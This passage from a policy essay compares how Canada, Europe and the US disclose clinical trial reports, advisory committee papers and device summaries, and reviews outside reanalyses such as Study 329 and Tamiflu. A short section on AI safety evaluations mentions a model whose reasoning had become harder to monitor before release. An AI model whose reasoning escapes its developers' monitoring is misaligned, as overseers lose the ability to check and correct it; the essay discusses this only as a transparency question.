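The researcher Peter Doshi asked Health Canada for the study reports on three vaccines against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, and on the flu drugs Tamiflu and Relenza. The department would release them only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, and it denied his request when he refused. In *Doshi v. Canada* (2018), the Federal Court found the department's decision unreasonable. Justice Sébastien Grammond held that a blanket demand for secrecy defeated the law's aim of making trials more transparent, and he ordered the department to release the data.

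The general rules followed in March 2019. *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (2019), published in the Canadian government's official journal, the Canada Gazette, sets them out with the government's reasons. Clinical information stops being confidential after the final decision, with two exceptions. A company can protect trial data that it did not use to support the application, perhaps because it is planning another use for the drug. It can also protect descriptions of tests that only it uses, but not their results.

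Companies propose redactions, as in Europe, but Health Canada makes the final decision. If a company doesn't reply, the department does the redacting itself. The minister may legally release the information without telling the company, though in practice the department consults the company first. Users must agree not to exploit the files commercially or try to identify patients.

Industry objected that outsiders might reanalyse the data badly and encourage doctors to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. The government replied that other scientists could criticise a poor reanalysis as they would any other paper. That answer is reasonable for the scientific literature but less convincing for a claim that spreads online before any expert has examined it. Academic groups complained instead that withholding details of a company's tests could prevent a proper reanalysis. The government published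 the final regulations without changing the draft.

Unlike Policy 0070, the Canadian rules cover higher-risk medical devices such as hip implants and pacemakers. They also cover drugs approved before 2019, on request. The government argued that otherwise the public would have no access to data on most of the medicines Canadians were already taking.

Canada's publication rules cover rejected products too, but by April 2021 all the files that Health Canada had posted on its own initiative, for 73 products, were for approvals. For the same date, Ulrich and Lurie count 147 European procedures covering 123 products, and 12 of those procedures were applications that companies had withdrawn. Canada's rules may explain part of the difference. A company that cancels its submission there before a final decision keeps the file out of the scheme, so it can avoid publication when it expects a refusal.

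Over that period, Health Canada took a median of 150 days from decision to publication, somewhat over its 120-day target, while the EMA took 511. Anyone in the world can read the Canadian files without an account. *Transparency too little, too late?*, a 2020 paper on disclosure during the pandemic, describes how eligible people could obtain anonymised patient-level records from completed trials if they agreed to protect personal information.

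### The FDA asks for nine reports

The FDA's pilot, which began in January 2018, was a voluntary version of the European scheme. Gottlieb planned to post the main text of study reports for nine newly approved drugs, along with the protocols and statistical plans. CenterWatch's *FDA to Begin Publishing Clinical Study Reports & Possibly Select CRLs* quotes him as saying the agency had never before proactively released such reports.

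Only Janssen took part in the FDA's pilot, with its prostate cancer drug Erleada. The FDA posted the report on Erleada 33 days after approving the drug, so speed was not the problem. In 2019 the agency asked the public whether it should concentrate instead on a new kind of review document. Cochrane replied with *An Open Letter in Response to the FDA's Public Comment Request* (2019), whose signatories included the network's editor-in-chief. The FDA ended the pilot in March 2020.

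Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, saw the cost of preparing the same report several times under different countries' redaction rules as a problem. She suggested an international library run by an independent body. Companies would automatically post their summaries and an index of studies, and would prepare full reports on request. They could also opt out and follow each country's own rules (Brennan, 2020, *FDA Ends CSR Pilot, Plots New Approach for Disclosing Study Reports*).

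Her point about cost has some merit, but the European and Canadian files suggest that the problem is manageable. For Darzalex, a blood cancer drug, the EMA released 28 documents and Health Canada 29, in the same categories and with similar redactions. Health Canada also accepts files already prepared for the EMA. The voluntary design seems to explain the single report better than cost does. A company that joined would have disclosed information to rivals that did not have to disclose theirs, and the FDA had nothing to offer it for joining.

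The FDA's replacement was the integrated review, which starts with an executive summary, continues with a joint assessment by the different specialists and puts supporting analyses in appendices. To show how it would look, the FDA rewrote its review of two HIV drugs from Merck. More than 50 academics asked the agency to keep its original reviews as well. Peter Stein, who directed its Office of New Drugs, said that the new format would leave out nothing from the old packages. Even if he was right, an integrated review could not replace a study report, because the review is the FDA's own account.

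Americans still depend on the Freedom of Information Act to get study reports. The researchers who asked the FDA for the Sovaldi and Harvoni files waited 918 days and needed several appeals and court filings to get them. The EMA took 968 days, and Health Canada took 155 days for one drug and 351 for the other. But the FDA released material that the other two agencies did not, including its letters to and from the company, reports of visits to trial sites, and heavily redacted participant-level data. Its study reports averaged 473 pages, while the EMA's copies of reports on the same trials averaged 179.

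### Does anyone read them?

Publishing two million pages a year makes little sense if nobody uses them. During Canada's consultation, several respondents doubted that anyone could measure the health benefits or show that they justified the effort. The government replied only that Parliament had already accepted the cost. Even the researchers who might gain most have been slow to use the files. In one survey, 3% of Cochrane review authors had obtained data from a regulator.

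Requests in Canada are some evidence of demand. By April 2021 Health Canada had dealt with 70 requests covering 55 products, or fewer than three requests a month. But 20 of the products were medical devices, for which the EMA's scheme publishes nothing, so people were asking for files they had little chance of getting elsewhere. Health Canada posts the files it releases for anyone to read, so one request can serve many readers.

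The newer European figures are more mixed. Use of the EMA's clinical data website rose in 2024 after publication resumed, and levelled off in 2025. The agency does not say how many people used the site. Its count of document requests is more revealing, though it covers every kind of document, not just trial reports.

| Who asked the EMA for documents in 2025 | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug industry | 336 | 45% |
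| Universities and research institutes | 137 | 18% |
| Consultants | 86 | 12% |
| Lawyers | 65 | 9% |
| Patients and consumers | 47 | 6% |
| Health professionals | 29 | 5% |
| Media | 11 | 2% |
| Others | 21 | 3% |

Companies request the most documents, and some of the consultants and lawyers who request them probably work for companies too. This supports the industry's claim that rivals study each other's files, but it weakens the claim that openness hurts the industry as a whole. Whether a particular company gains or loses depends on how often it files before its rivals.

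Publishing a file can be worthwhile even if few people read it. One careful reader can find a mistake that affects thousands of patients, as happened with some of the files that researchers later reanalysed. Companies may also write more candid summaries if they know that anyone can compare them with the study reports, though download counts don't measure this effect. Low readership is, however, a reason to publish some files on request, as Canada does for older drugs and as Woodcock proposed. That saves work only if the agency answers quickly, and the EMA's queue suggests that it might not.

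### What AI Now took from the FDA

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, looked at this history for ideas about AI in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The paper takes no position on whether AI needs its own regulator. One of its main conclusions is that a regulator can create knowledge as well as block dangerous products. Companies once had little reason to find out exactly how their drugs worked or whom they harmed. Because the FDA could keep a drug off the market, they had to run trials and write down the results.

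The institute thinks AI needs openness more urgently, because developers have reasons to avoid it and outsiders struggle even to work out which companies are involved in a system. It recommends, at a minimum, requiring developers to document their general-purpose models, including the training data. It is more doubtful about copying the FDA's approval process for these models, since nobody can list in advance all the harms to test for. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system, might be a better guide.

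This argument gives stronger support for making companies produce evidence than for publishing it. For decades the FDA forced companies to run trials while keeping their study reports confidential, so its history can't show that producing knowledge requires publishing the file. The public mostly got the agency's own reviews, which sometimes contradicted the company. AI Now Institute recognises this gap. It warns that an agency's leaders could use secrecy to avoid second-guessing, and notes that small AI firms may fear that larger ones will exploit details of products still in development. The institute leaves for further study whether an AI regulator should publish the companies' own documents or only enough for the public to check the regulator's conclusions.

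## The case for partial disclosure through committee papers and device summaries

For some drugs, usually the contested ones, the FDA already discloses more than a short summary but less than the whole file. It publishes a detailed account of the evidence shortly before it decides, and outside experts debate that account in public.

Supporters of partial disclosure care most about timing. European files have typically appeared more than a year after the decision, when doctors may already be prescribing the drug. Length matters too, because a doctor or a journalist can read a briefing document of a few hundred pages, while reading one of the European files takes a research team. Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, told reporters that public meetings help the agency's staff "find out what other experts think before they make their final decisions", according to *FDA moves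 to cut expert panel input on new drugs* in Becker's Hospital Review. In the supporters' view, the participant-level data and the manufacturing details can stay with the regulator.

### How an advisory committee works

An advisory committee is a panel of outsiders whom the FDA consults on difficult questions. The agency has more than 30 of them, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Their members include doctors, statisticians, patient advocates and consumer representatives. Some serve for several years, and the FDA adds temporary voting members who know the disease in question (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, 2024). Members declare their financial interests on a form, which the agency checks for conflicts before each meeting.

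Suppose the FDA worries about the 80 people who left the heart tablet's trial early, and wants outside advice. The FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) sets out a timetable, counted in business days before the meeting. About 55 days before, the agency tells the company about the meeting and explains what it will cover. The company then writes a briefing document that makes its case. If it wants to keep part of the document secret, it sends a complete version and a redacted one 42 days before, with a detailed reason for each deletion. By day 34, the FDA says which redactions it accepts. The two sides discuss the rest for about a week, and the FDA gives its final decision on day 28.

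A company that disagrees with the decision can cut the disputed passage from its document or sue. If it sues, the FDA holds back the disputed text and may postpone the meeting. A company that asks for no redactions can submit its document as late as day 22, which gives it four extra weeks to write.

FDA staff usually prepare their own briefing document. The company sees it before publication and can object to the release of confidential information. Committee members get complete versions of both the company's document and the FDA's two to four weeks before the meeting, but may not discuss the confidential parts in open session. The public gets redacted versions at least two full business days beforehand.

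The published documents normally include the protocols, the statistical analyses, and summaries of the trial results and side effects. The FDA normally withholds raw data, manufacturing methods and the names of suppliers. Some of the published material would have been confidential a few months earlier. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 entitles the public to what a committee receives, except material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA also relies on its power to disclose selected summaries when an issue needs public discussion. It reasons that everyone involved knows the committee will discuss the results openly.

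An outsider could read an FDA statistician's estimate of how much the dropouts matter, but would have only about two days to find someone who could judge whether it was reasonable.

At the meeting, the company and the FDA each present their analysis, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses and votes on questions the FDA has written. The vote is advisory, so the agency can approve a drug that every member voted against or reject one they all supported.

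### Aducanumab, November 2020

On 6 November 2020, the committee considered aducanumab, a Biogen drug for Alzheimer's disease that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen had run two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients each, and stopped both in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. Fuller data then changed the result for EMERGE, where patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, on a scale of memory and daily functioning. In ENGAGE, the high-dose patients did about 2% worse than the placebo group.

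The FDA's neurology staff thought EMERGE was persuasive enough. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* summarises two possible reasons they gave for ENGAGE's failure. ENGAGE may have had an uneven share of "rapid progressors", patients who get worse unusually fast. Biogen had also changed the dosing plan partway through, which affected the two trials differently, so fewer ENGAGE patients may have received the full dose for long enough.

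The agency's statisticians disagreed and called for a new trial. NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee* reports that their final slide at the meeting referred to "compellingly conflicting phase 3 evidence". Phase 3 trials are the large ones that companies rely on for approval. The neurologists gave their reasons after the results were known, which was a problem because anyone who looks hard enough for a reason why the disappointing trial went wrong will probably find one. Nobody had looked as hard for reasons to think EMERGE's good result was luck.

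Anyone could read both opinions before the meeting, but the FDA hadn't given them equal prominence. The company and the agency normally write separate briefing documents, but for aducanumab they wrote a joint one that took the favourable view, with the statistical review in an appendix. The agency released the papers on 4 November, and Biogen's shares rose 44%, according to Citeline's *Outlook For Biogen's Aducanumab Brightens Based On FDA Clues*.

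The meeting lasted seven hours. The first vote was on whether EMERGE gave strong evidence of effectiveness, "viewed independently and without regard for" ENGAGE (BioSpace, 2020), so members had to set aside the main reason for doubt. They then voted on PRIME, an earlier and smaller trial, and on two broader questions. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* gives the results of the later votes.

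| Question to the 11 voting members | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE alone give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME give supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that it affects the disease's biology? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the main evidence that it works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

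Members of the FDA's aducanumab advisory committee praised the statistical review, according to Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing*. They also pointed out that when one trial succeeds and one fails, the success is as likely as the failure to be the fluke. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reports that some of them found it hard to tell the FDA's opinions from Biogen's in the document the two had produced jointly. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2020) called the document unprecedented and argued that such close collaboration had compromised the review. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, nonetheless wanted to make joint documents standard for cancer drugs. Caleb Alexander, an epidemiologist on the aducanumab committee, thought joint documents were risky and cited this case (Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do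 Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab*).

Alexander's argument is stronger. A joint document saves readers from reading the same results twice, but readers often most need to see where the authors disagree. In 2020, readers could find the statisticians' dissent because the FDA attached their full review. If the agency had blended the dissent into the shared text, the public might have seen only a sentence about "some uncertainty".

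The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 because it removed amyloid. The agency used accelerated approval, a route for drugs that improve a measure likely to predict a benefit to patients, but it had not asked its advisory committee whether removing amyloid was a good enough reason to approve the drug. Staff of the House Oversight Committee (2022) later investigated how the agency had worked with Biogen. The advisory committee's papers and votes did not stop the approval, but they let doctors and insurers know the objections seven months before it. The FDA usually publishes its statistical review only after approving a drug.

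### How often the FDA asks, and how often it listens

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and reports that 88% of the FDA's actions matched the vote. This doesn't show that the advice changed much, because the committees and the agency were looking at the same evidence and would often have agreed anyway. When they differed, the FDA was usually more lenient. According to a later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, it approved drugs after negative votes and seldom called the advisers back first. Daval told a conference that the FDA overrode objections in this way about once a year, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*.

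The bigger change was that the FDA consulted committees much less often. It referred 55% of the drugs it approved to a committee in 2010 but only 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. The pandemic may partly explain the 2021 figure, but the decline began well before it.

The number of FDA advisory committee meetings fell again in 2025. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, counts 14 across the agency, down from 38 in 2024. The investment bank Jefferies counted more narrowly and found seven, all early in the year. The FDA went against the committee in three of those seven, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024 (BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). Seven meetings are too few to show a trend, but two of the three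 disagreements were approvals after negative votes, which fits the older pattern.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's top drug regulator, said he didn't think meetings on individual drugs were needed. He thought their main use was to show the public how the agency worked, and that publishing rejection letters achieved much the same, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Public Citizen replied in its newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills, that the letters contain the FDA's thinking, while the meetings bring in outside views before the agency decides. A simpler objection is that the FDA approved aducanumab, so there would have been no rejection letter to publish.

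Tidmarsh left that autumn, but the criticism continued. In March 2026 a senior official spoke anonymously to reporters about UniQure's experimental treatment for Huntington's disease. Lawrence reports that he called committees slow and costly and said that the experts "do not do their homework". Preparing for a meeting can also be expensive for companies. The FDA told Sydnexis, which makes eye drops for short-sighted children, to prepare for a meeting, then cancelled it after the company had spent millions. But that complaint is about the cancellation, and the FDA has since told Sydnexis that it will get a meeting.

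The FDA held its first drug meeting in nine months on 30 April 2026, and others followed after Makary left. Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne is the most useful case, because the agency had scheduled a meeting on it in 2025, cancelled it, and then rejected the drug. When a committee considered the therapy in July 2026, the agency said in its briefing document that the trial had missed its main goals. The company disputed this at the meeting, and the committee voted 9 to 3 against recommending the drug. The next day the same committee voted 10 to 3 for a melanoma treatment from Replimune that the FDA had rejected twice (Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*). In both cases, independent experts heard the agency and the company answer each other, which a published letter cannot provide.

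The quality of the experts is now a worry. Shortly before those meetings, the committee had only four standing members, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*. Three agency officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, a job that career staff used to do. In a September announcement (FDA, 2026), acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas invited scientists and consumer representatives across the country to apply. By 1 December the White House had picked another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026). The FDA can usually choose whether to hold a meeting, so each new leader can reopen or close this source of information.

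### Device summaries

Committees review some medical devices too. In September 2026, one voted in favour of Grail's blood test for many kinds of cancer, though BioWorld reports that concerns remained. Most devices never go to a committee, so outsiders depend on written summaries.

When the FDA approves one of the riskiest devices, such as a pacemaker or an artificial heart valve, US law requires it to publish a detailed Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data. The summary describes the device, the alternatives, the laboratory tests, the design and results of the clinical trials, and the FDA's reasons. The company usually writes the first draft and the agency edits it. The summary is far more informative than a press release and appears with the decision, but it gives one agreed account and is unlikely to include a dissent like the one on aducanumab. Most lower-risk devices reach the market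 because they resemble an older product, and for those the public gets a much shorter summary or sometimes just a promise to supply information on request.

Ulrich and Lurie note that the FDA does not disclose the "not approvable" letters it sends to companies when it isn't satisfied with a high-risk device. The law also calls for a public summary when the agency formally denies approval, but such a letter isn't a formal denial, and the company can add new data or withdraw its application. Suppose a new heart valve causes too many strokes in its trial, and the company withdraws its application after getting a letter. Surgeons in another country where the valve is already on sale may never learn why the FDA objected. Since 2025 the FDA has published many of the equivalent letters for drugs, but it has not explained why it treats devices differently.

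Device manufacturers in the European Union pay a "notified body", an organisation authorised by a national government, to certify their products. No single agency approves devices. For implants and other high-risk devices, the manufacturer must write a summary of safety and clinical performance, covering the clinical evidence, the remaining risks and the alternatives. Where patients would use the information, the summary must include a version they can understand. The notified body checks the summary and puts it in Eudamed, the EU's device database.

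Eudamed is years behind schedule. In November 2025 the European Commission declared four of its six parts ready and made them compulsory from 28 May 2026. These include the part for certificates, which holds the summaries. Notified bodies have until May 2027 to enter older certificates, so at the end of 2026 a patient with an older hip implant may find nothing in Eudamed and have to ask the manufacturer. Even if the database were complete, its summaries would still be written by manufacturers and checked by notified bodies that the manufacturers pay. The FDA's summary also starts with the company's draft, but the agency signs it and has to defend it.

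### A public list of judgment calls in AI safety tests

System cards have a similar weakness, since the developer writes them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Martino Lena proposes a fix that would not require publishing the full test files. She argues that a safety evaluation depends on decisions that science can't settle, such as when to stop testing, and that developers present these decisions as technical details.

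One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refuses dangerous tasks in capability tests, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes. Suppose the model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70 under OpenAI's rule and 40 under a rule that treats refusals as failures. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, because it assumes the model could have done what it declined to do. But a reader who compared the 70 with another developer's 40 might think Astra was much more dangerous, even though the two models had behaved identically.

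She also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend. Better measurement could show how much harder monitoring had become, but someone would still have to decide how much difficulty is acceptable.

Under her proposal, the AI Office would keep a public list of the steps in a model's development that involve such judgments, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Each developer would say what it decided at each step and on what principle. The office wouldn't tell developers what to decide, but both it and outsiders could see which ones stood apart and ask them why. The current EU code of practice asks for some justifications, but Martino Lena thinks it leaves developers too free to choose which decisions to explain.

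The idea would take little work to carry out and poses little information hazard, since a rule for scoring refusals doesn't help anyone make a weapon. It would also make system cards easier to compare. Its weakness is that developers would describe their own choices. Martino Lena found all three of her examples in public documents, so they show that existing disclosures are hard to use, but not whether developers would admit to decisions they have so far kept quiet about. The aducanumab papers were valuable because a statistician who had the data and didn't work for Biogen explained why he disagreed. An outsider could use a list of judgment calls to decide where to look for that kind of disagreement, but somebody independent would still have to see the test results.

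### Where the three views part

Supporters of confidentiality, full publication and partial disclosure disagree partly about facts. They disagree about what summaries omit, because publishing study reports adds little if a regulator's review or briefing documents already contain what matters. They also disagree about whether openness settles disputes, since opposing experts can read the same published data and still disagree. Defenders of confidentiality assume that a regulator's staff can do all the necessary reading, which depends on how many staff it has, who pays them and what they can test. They also need a court, legislature or auditor to catch the mistakes a regulator makes in private, while the other two camps expect outside readers to do at least part of that job.

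## What outsiders found when they reanalysed the trial reports

The public account of a drug may be a journal article, a long FDA review or a short notice explaining a decision, and one can omit a fact that another reports. So for each reanalysis, it matters where the researchers got their data and which document they contradicted.

### Antidepressants in journals and in FDA reviews

Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application and the analysis they plan. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used this record to check the published literature. They collected the FDA's statistical and medical reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and then searched for a journal article on each trial. They found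 the reviews of the four newer drugs on the FDA's website and used paper copies for the other eight, which colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, meaning that the drug beat placebo on the measure the company had chosen in advance. All but one of these were published in journals. Of the 36 trials the agency had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as successes, and only three were published with results that agreed with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who had read every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, while the FDA counted 38 in 74, or 51%. Nine of the 11 misleading articles left out the result on the planned main measure, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result.

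Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation (how widely patients' scores vary). The average was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's reviews, so the literature overstated the benefit by about a third. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average benefit would be about 2.5 points instead of 3.3. The drugs still beat placebo overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had held back the disappointing results or journals had turned them down.

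All of these findings came from the FDA's own account, so outsiders could see the bias without clinical study reports or patient records. The agency had held some of the figures for about twenty years, but it took outsiders to compare them with the journal articles.

The gap has since narrowed. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs), six were never published, and the company behind the other two combined them in one favourable article. The average effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's reviews. For the two newest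 drugs, the two sources agreed almost exactly. New rules on registering trials probably helped, though the researchers accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

### Tamiflu and the limits of a study report

A Cochrane team reviewed the flu drugs Tamiflu and Relenza using the companies' own trial reports instead of journal articles. For *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), Jefferson, Jones and colleagues obtained 107 clinical study reports from the EMA and the manufacturers, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline. They also read comments by the American, European and Japanese regulators. Their formal analysis covered 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants and 26 Relenza trials with 14,628.

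In adults, Tamiflu cut the time until symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3. It did not significantly reduce hospital admissions. Patients taking it reported pneumonia less often, by one percentage point. But the difference wasn't significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, and no trial had defined pneumonia. The drug caused nausea in about one adult in 28 and vomiting in one in 22. Taken as a preventive, it lowered the chance of flu with symptoms by about three percentage points. The reports also showed that the placebos might have contained active substances, which nobody could have learned from a short summary. If a placebo upset some people's stomachs, the trials would have understated the drug's side effects.

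Governments had stockpiled Tamiflu partly in the hope that it would prevent serious complications. A 2003 article that pooled ten Roche trials had reported fewer chest complications and hospital admissions, but the Cochrane review undercut that claim. The American label already carried a warning that nobody had shown the drug to prevent serious bacterial complications. The European product information, however, cited fewer chest complications, so the review contradicted one regulator's public account as well as the journals.

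Genentech (2014), Roche's American subsidiary, said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the Cochrane review and that 100 regulators had relied on its data. Roche objected that Cochrane had used whole-trial results instead of participant-level data, which allow more precise estimates. It pointed to a study of patient-level data from nearly 30,000 people in a pandemic, in which treated patients had a 19% lower risk of death. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept recommending both Tamiflu and Relenza. According to BioCentury's *CDC continues to recommend Tamiflu, Relenza*, the agency said that the trials were too small to measure hospital admissions or deaths, and that Cochrane had ignored many observational studies, in which doctors chose whom to treat. A New Zealand medicines committee also rejected the review, according to CEBM's *Tamiflu as a treatment for influenza*.

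The objection about size is a good one, because few healthy adults with flu go to hospital and even 20 trials could miss a modest benefit. The observational studies are weaker support, because doctors may treat the patients who arrive early or seem more likely to recover. Statisticians published objections of this kind to the study of deaths. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a 2023 analysis that combined the study reports with newer trials, including some not run by industry, roughly agreed with Cochrane and found no clear reduction in admissions. It noted that if it had missed a benefit, doctors would still have to treat a very large number of people to keep one out of hospital.

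The two camps ended up closer on the drug's main effect. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes general agreement that Tamiflu, the brand name for oseltamivir, shortens symptoms in healthy adults by up to a day. Published estimates of the reduction run from 16.8 to 25.2 hours. Much of the remaining difference comes from which patients each side counted. Cochrane counted everyone who took the drug, because doctors usually prescribe it before knowing whether the patient has flu. Researchers funded by Roche concentrated on patients with laboratory-confirmed infections, since an antiviral can't be expected to help anyone else. The released files roughly settled how much relief the drug gives, but they could not provide reliable pneumonia diagnoses, because the trials had never made them properly.

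### A pregnancy drug and the women who left the trial

Diclectin, sold in the United States as Diclegis, is a combination of an antihistamine and vitamin B6 for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. Its American approval rested on one trial, DIC-301, in which doctors at six centres gave 280 women either the drug or a placebo for two weeks. The main measure was the change in a symptom score that runs from 3 (no symptoms) to 15.

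For their 2018 paper *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial*, Persaud, Meaney and colleagues obtained the clinical study report from Health Canada, including every participant's results. They had to sign the kind of confidentiality agreement that Doshi had refused. The records came as a PDF, so the team extracted the tables twice, once by hand and once with software, and compared the two versions.

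Outside researchers reproduced the published result exactly. Women on the drug improved 0.73 points more than women on placebo, with a p-value of 0.006. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

That result depended on how the company filled in missing scores. Of the women in the analysis, 101 of 131 on the drug and 86 of 125 on placebo gave a score on the last day. For the others, the company used their last recorded score, a method called last observation carried forward. If a woman on placebo scored 8 on day 4 and then dropped out, she would be counted as an 8 on day 15, although women who stayed in the placebo group had fallen to about 4 by then. More women left the placebo group, so the method made placebo look worse. The company had planned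 a second analysis, of women with complete data only, to check that the conclusion didn't depend on such choices. In that analysis, the gap shrank to 0.38 points, with a p-value of 0.107.

The two journal articles on the trial's effectiveness gave the first analysis and left out the second. But the FDA's public review had already disclosed that neither of the planned checks found a significant difference. The agency's statistician left it to the doctors to judge the clinical value of so small an effect, and the summary review said the effect was small but that women had no other approved treatment. So Persaud and colleagues contradicted the articles and the confidence of the guidelines that relied on them. They disagreed with the FDA about what to do with the numbers, but their findings were much the same as those it had published. Health Canada, which had the same file, concluded in a 2016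 review that the trial was "not definitive".

Persaud and colleagues also argue that the benefit was too small to matter, since the protocol had expected a difference of 3 points. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the placebo group finished at an average of 4.2 on a scale whose lowest score is 3. Even a drug that removed every symptom would have beaten placebo by only about 1.2 points on the last day. The trial could hardly have met the company's target, because most women got better anyway. Their recovery is a reason to doubt how much anyone needs the drug by the end of two weeks, but it doesn't show that the drug fails.

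The study report contained a few details that no summary mentioned. For example, it described a miscarriage on day 8 in the placebo group that was not among the recorded adverse events. Persaud and colleagues nevertheless found no important difference in harms between the groups. Nobody outside the team can easily check these findings, because the agreement barred them from sharing the file and Health Canada refused their request to publish it. They had also tried to get it from the EMA, which had no file on the drug, the FDA, which warned that an answer might take years, and the company, which didn't reply. Under the rules Canada adopted in 2019, anyone can now ask for such a report, but the patient records would stay closed.

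### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, tested the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) on depressed adolescents in a trial known as Study 329. The 2001 journal article on the trial presented the drug as safe and effective for them. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a critical essay on industry writing, recounts that a medical communications firm drafted the article from a summary of the company's final report, and that the company sent copies to doctors. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company for fraud, and the settlement required it to post trial results online.

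Outsiders now had the study report, but they had to go to the company for the records behind it. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury and colleagues, BMJ, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol. Over eight weeks, depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on an older antidepressant and 9.1 on placebo, differences that chance could easily explain. The team also read the case report forms of 34% of the 275 participants, through a remote-access system that GlaxoSmithKline controlled.

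The forms changed the account of harms. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the researchers judged some events to have been filed by the company under the wrong heading, such as "mood lability" for what they considered suicidal behaviour. A table in a study report only counts the labels, so someone had to read what the clinic had written about the patient to see that a label was wrong. The sample of forms was not random, because the team concentrated on participants who had left the trial after an adverse event. Recoding also involves judgment. Still, the reanalysis reversed both claims in the article.

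The reanalysis did not reverse the FDA's view of whether paroxetine worked. In 2002, a year after the journal article was published, an FDA reviewer considered Study 329 a failed trial, and the agency never approved the drug for depression in children.

### Where the omissions were

| Case | Who supplied the data | What happened to the journal account | How the regulator's public account fared |
|---|---|---|---|
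| Older antidepressants | The FDA, through its own reviews | Overstated the benefit by about a third | The FDA's reviews supplied the correction |
| Tamiflu | The EMA and the manufacturers | Claims about complications lost their support | The American label was already cautious, the European one less so |
| Diclectin | Health Canada, in confidence | Left out the unfavourable checks | The FDA's review had reported them |
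| Study 329 | The manufacturer | Reversed on benefit and harm | No approval, and an FDA reviewer had judged the trial a failure |

Journal articles did badly in all four cases, while the FDA's detailed reviews did well. This supports defenders of confidentiality, who say the agency's own account is enough, but only if the agency keeps publishing detailed reviews. The warning about Diclectin was in the statistical review, and the FDA has since moved to a single integrated review. The evidence also supports them only on products the agency approves, since a doctor in 2002 had no easy way to read an FDA reviewer's opinion of paroxetine in adolescents.

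Shorter regulatory documents are much less reliable. From 2005 Health Canada published a Summary Basis of Decision for each new drug. Technical writers drafted it from the reviewers' report, and the reviewers and the company could comment. For *Quality and Quantity of Information in Summary Basis of Decision Documents* (2014), Habibi and Lexchin read all 161 summaries up to April 2012 that described any trials. They checked each of the 456 trials for 14 facts that a doctor might want, such as the patients' ages, the results and the number who dropped out. They gave two points for a clear statement, one for a vague one and none for an omission.

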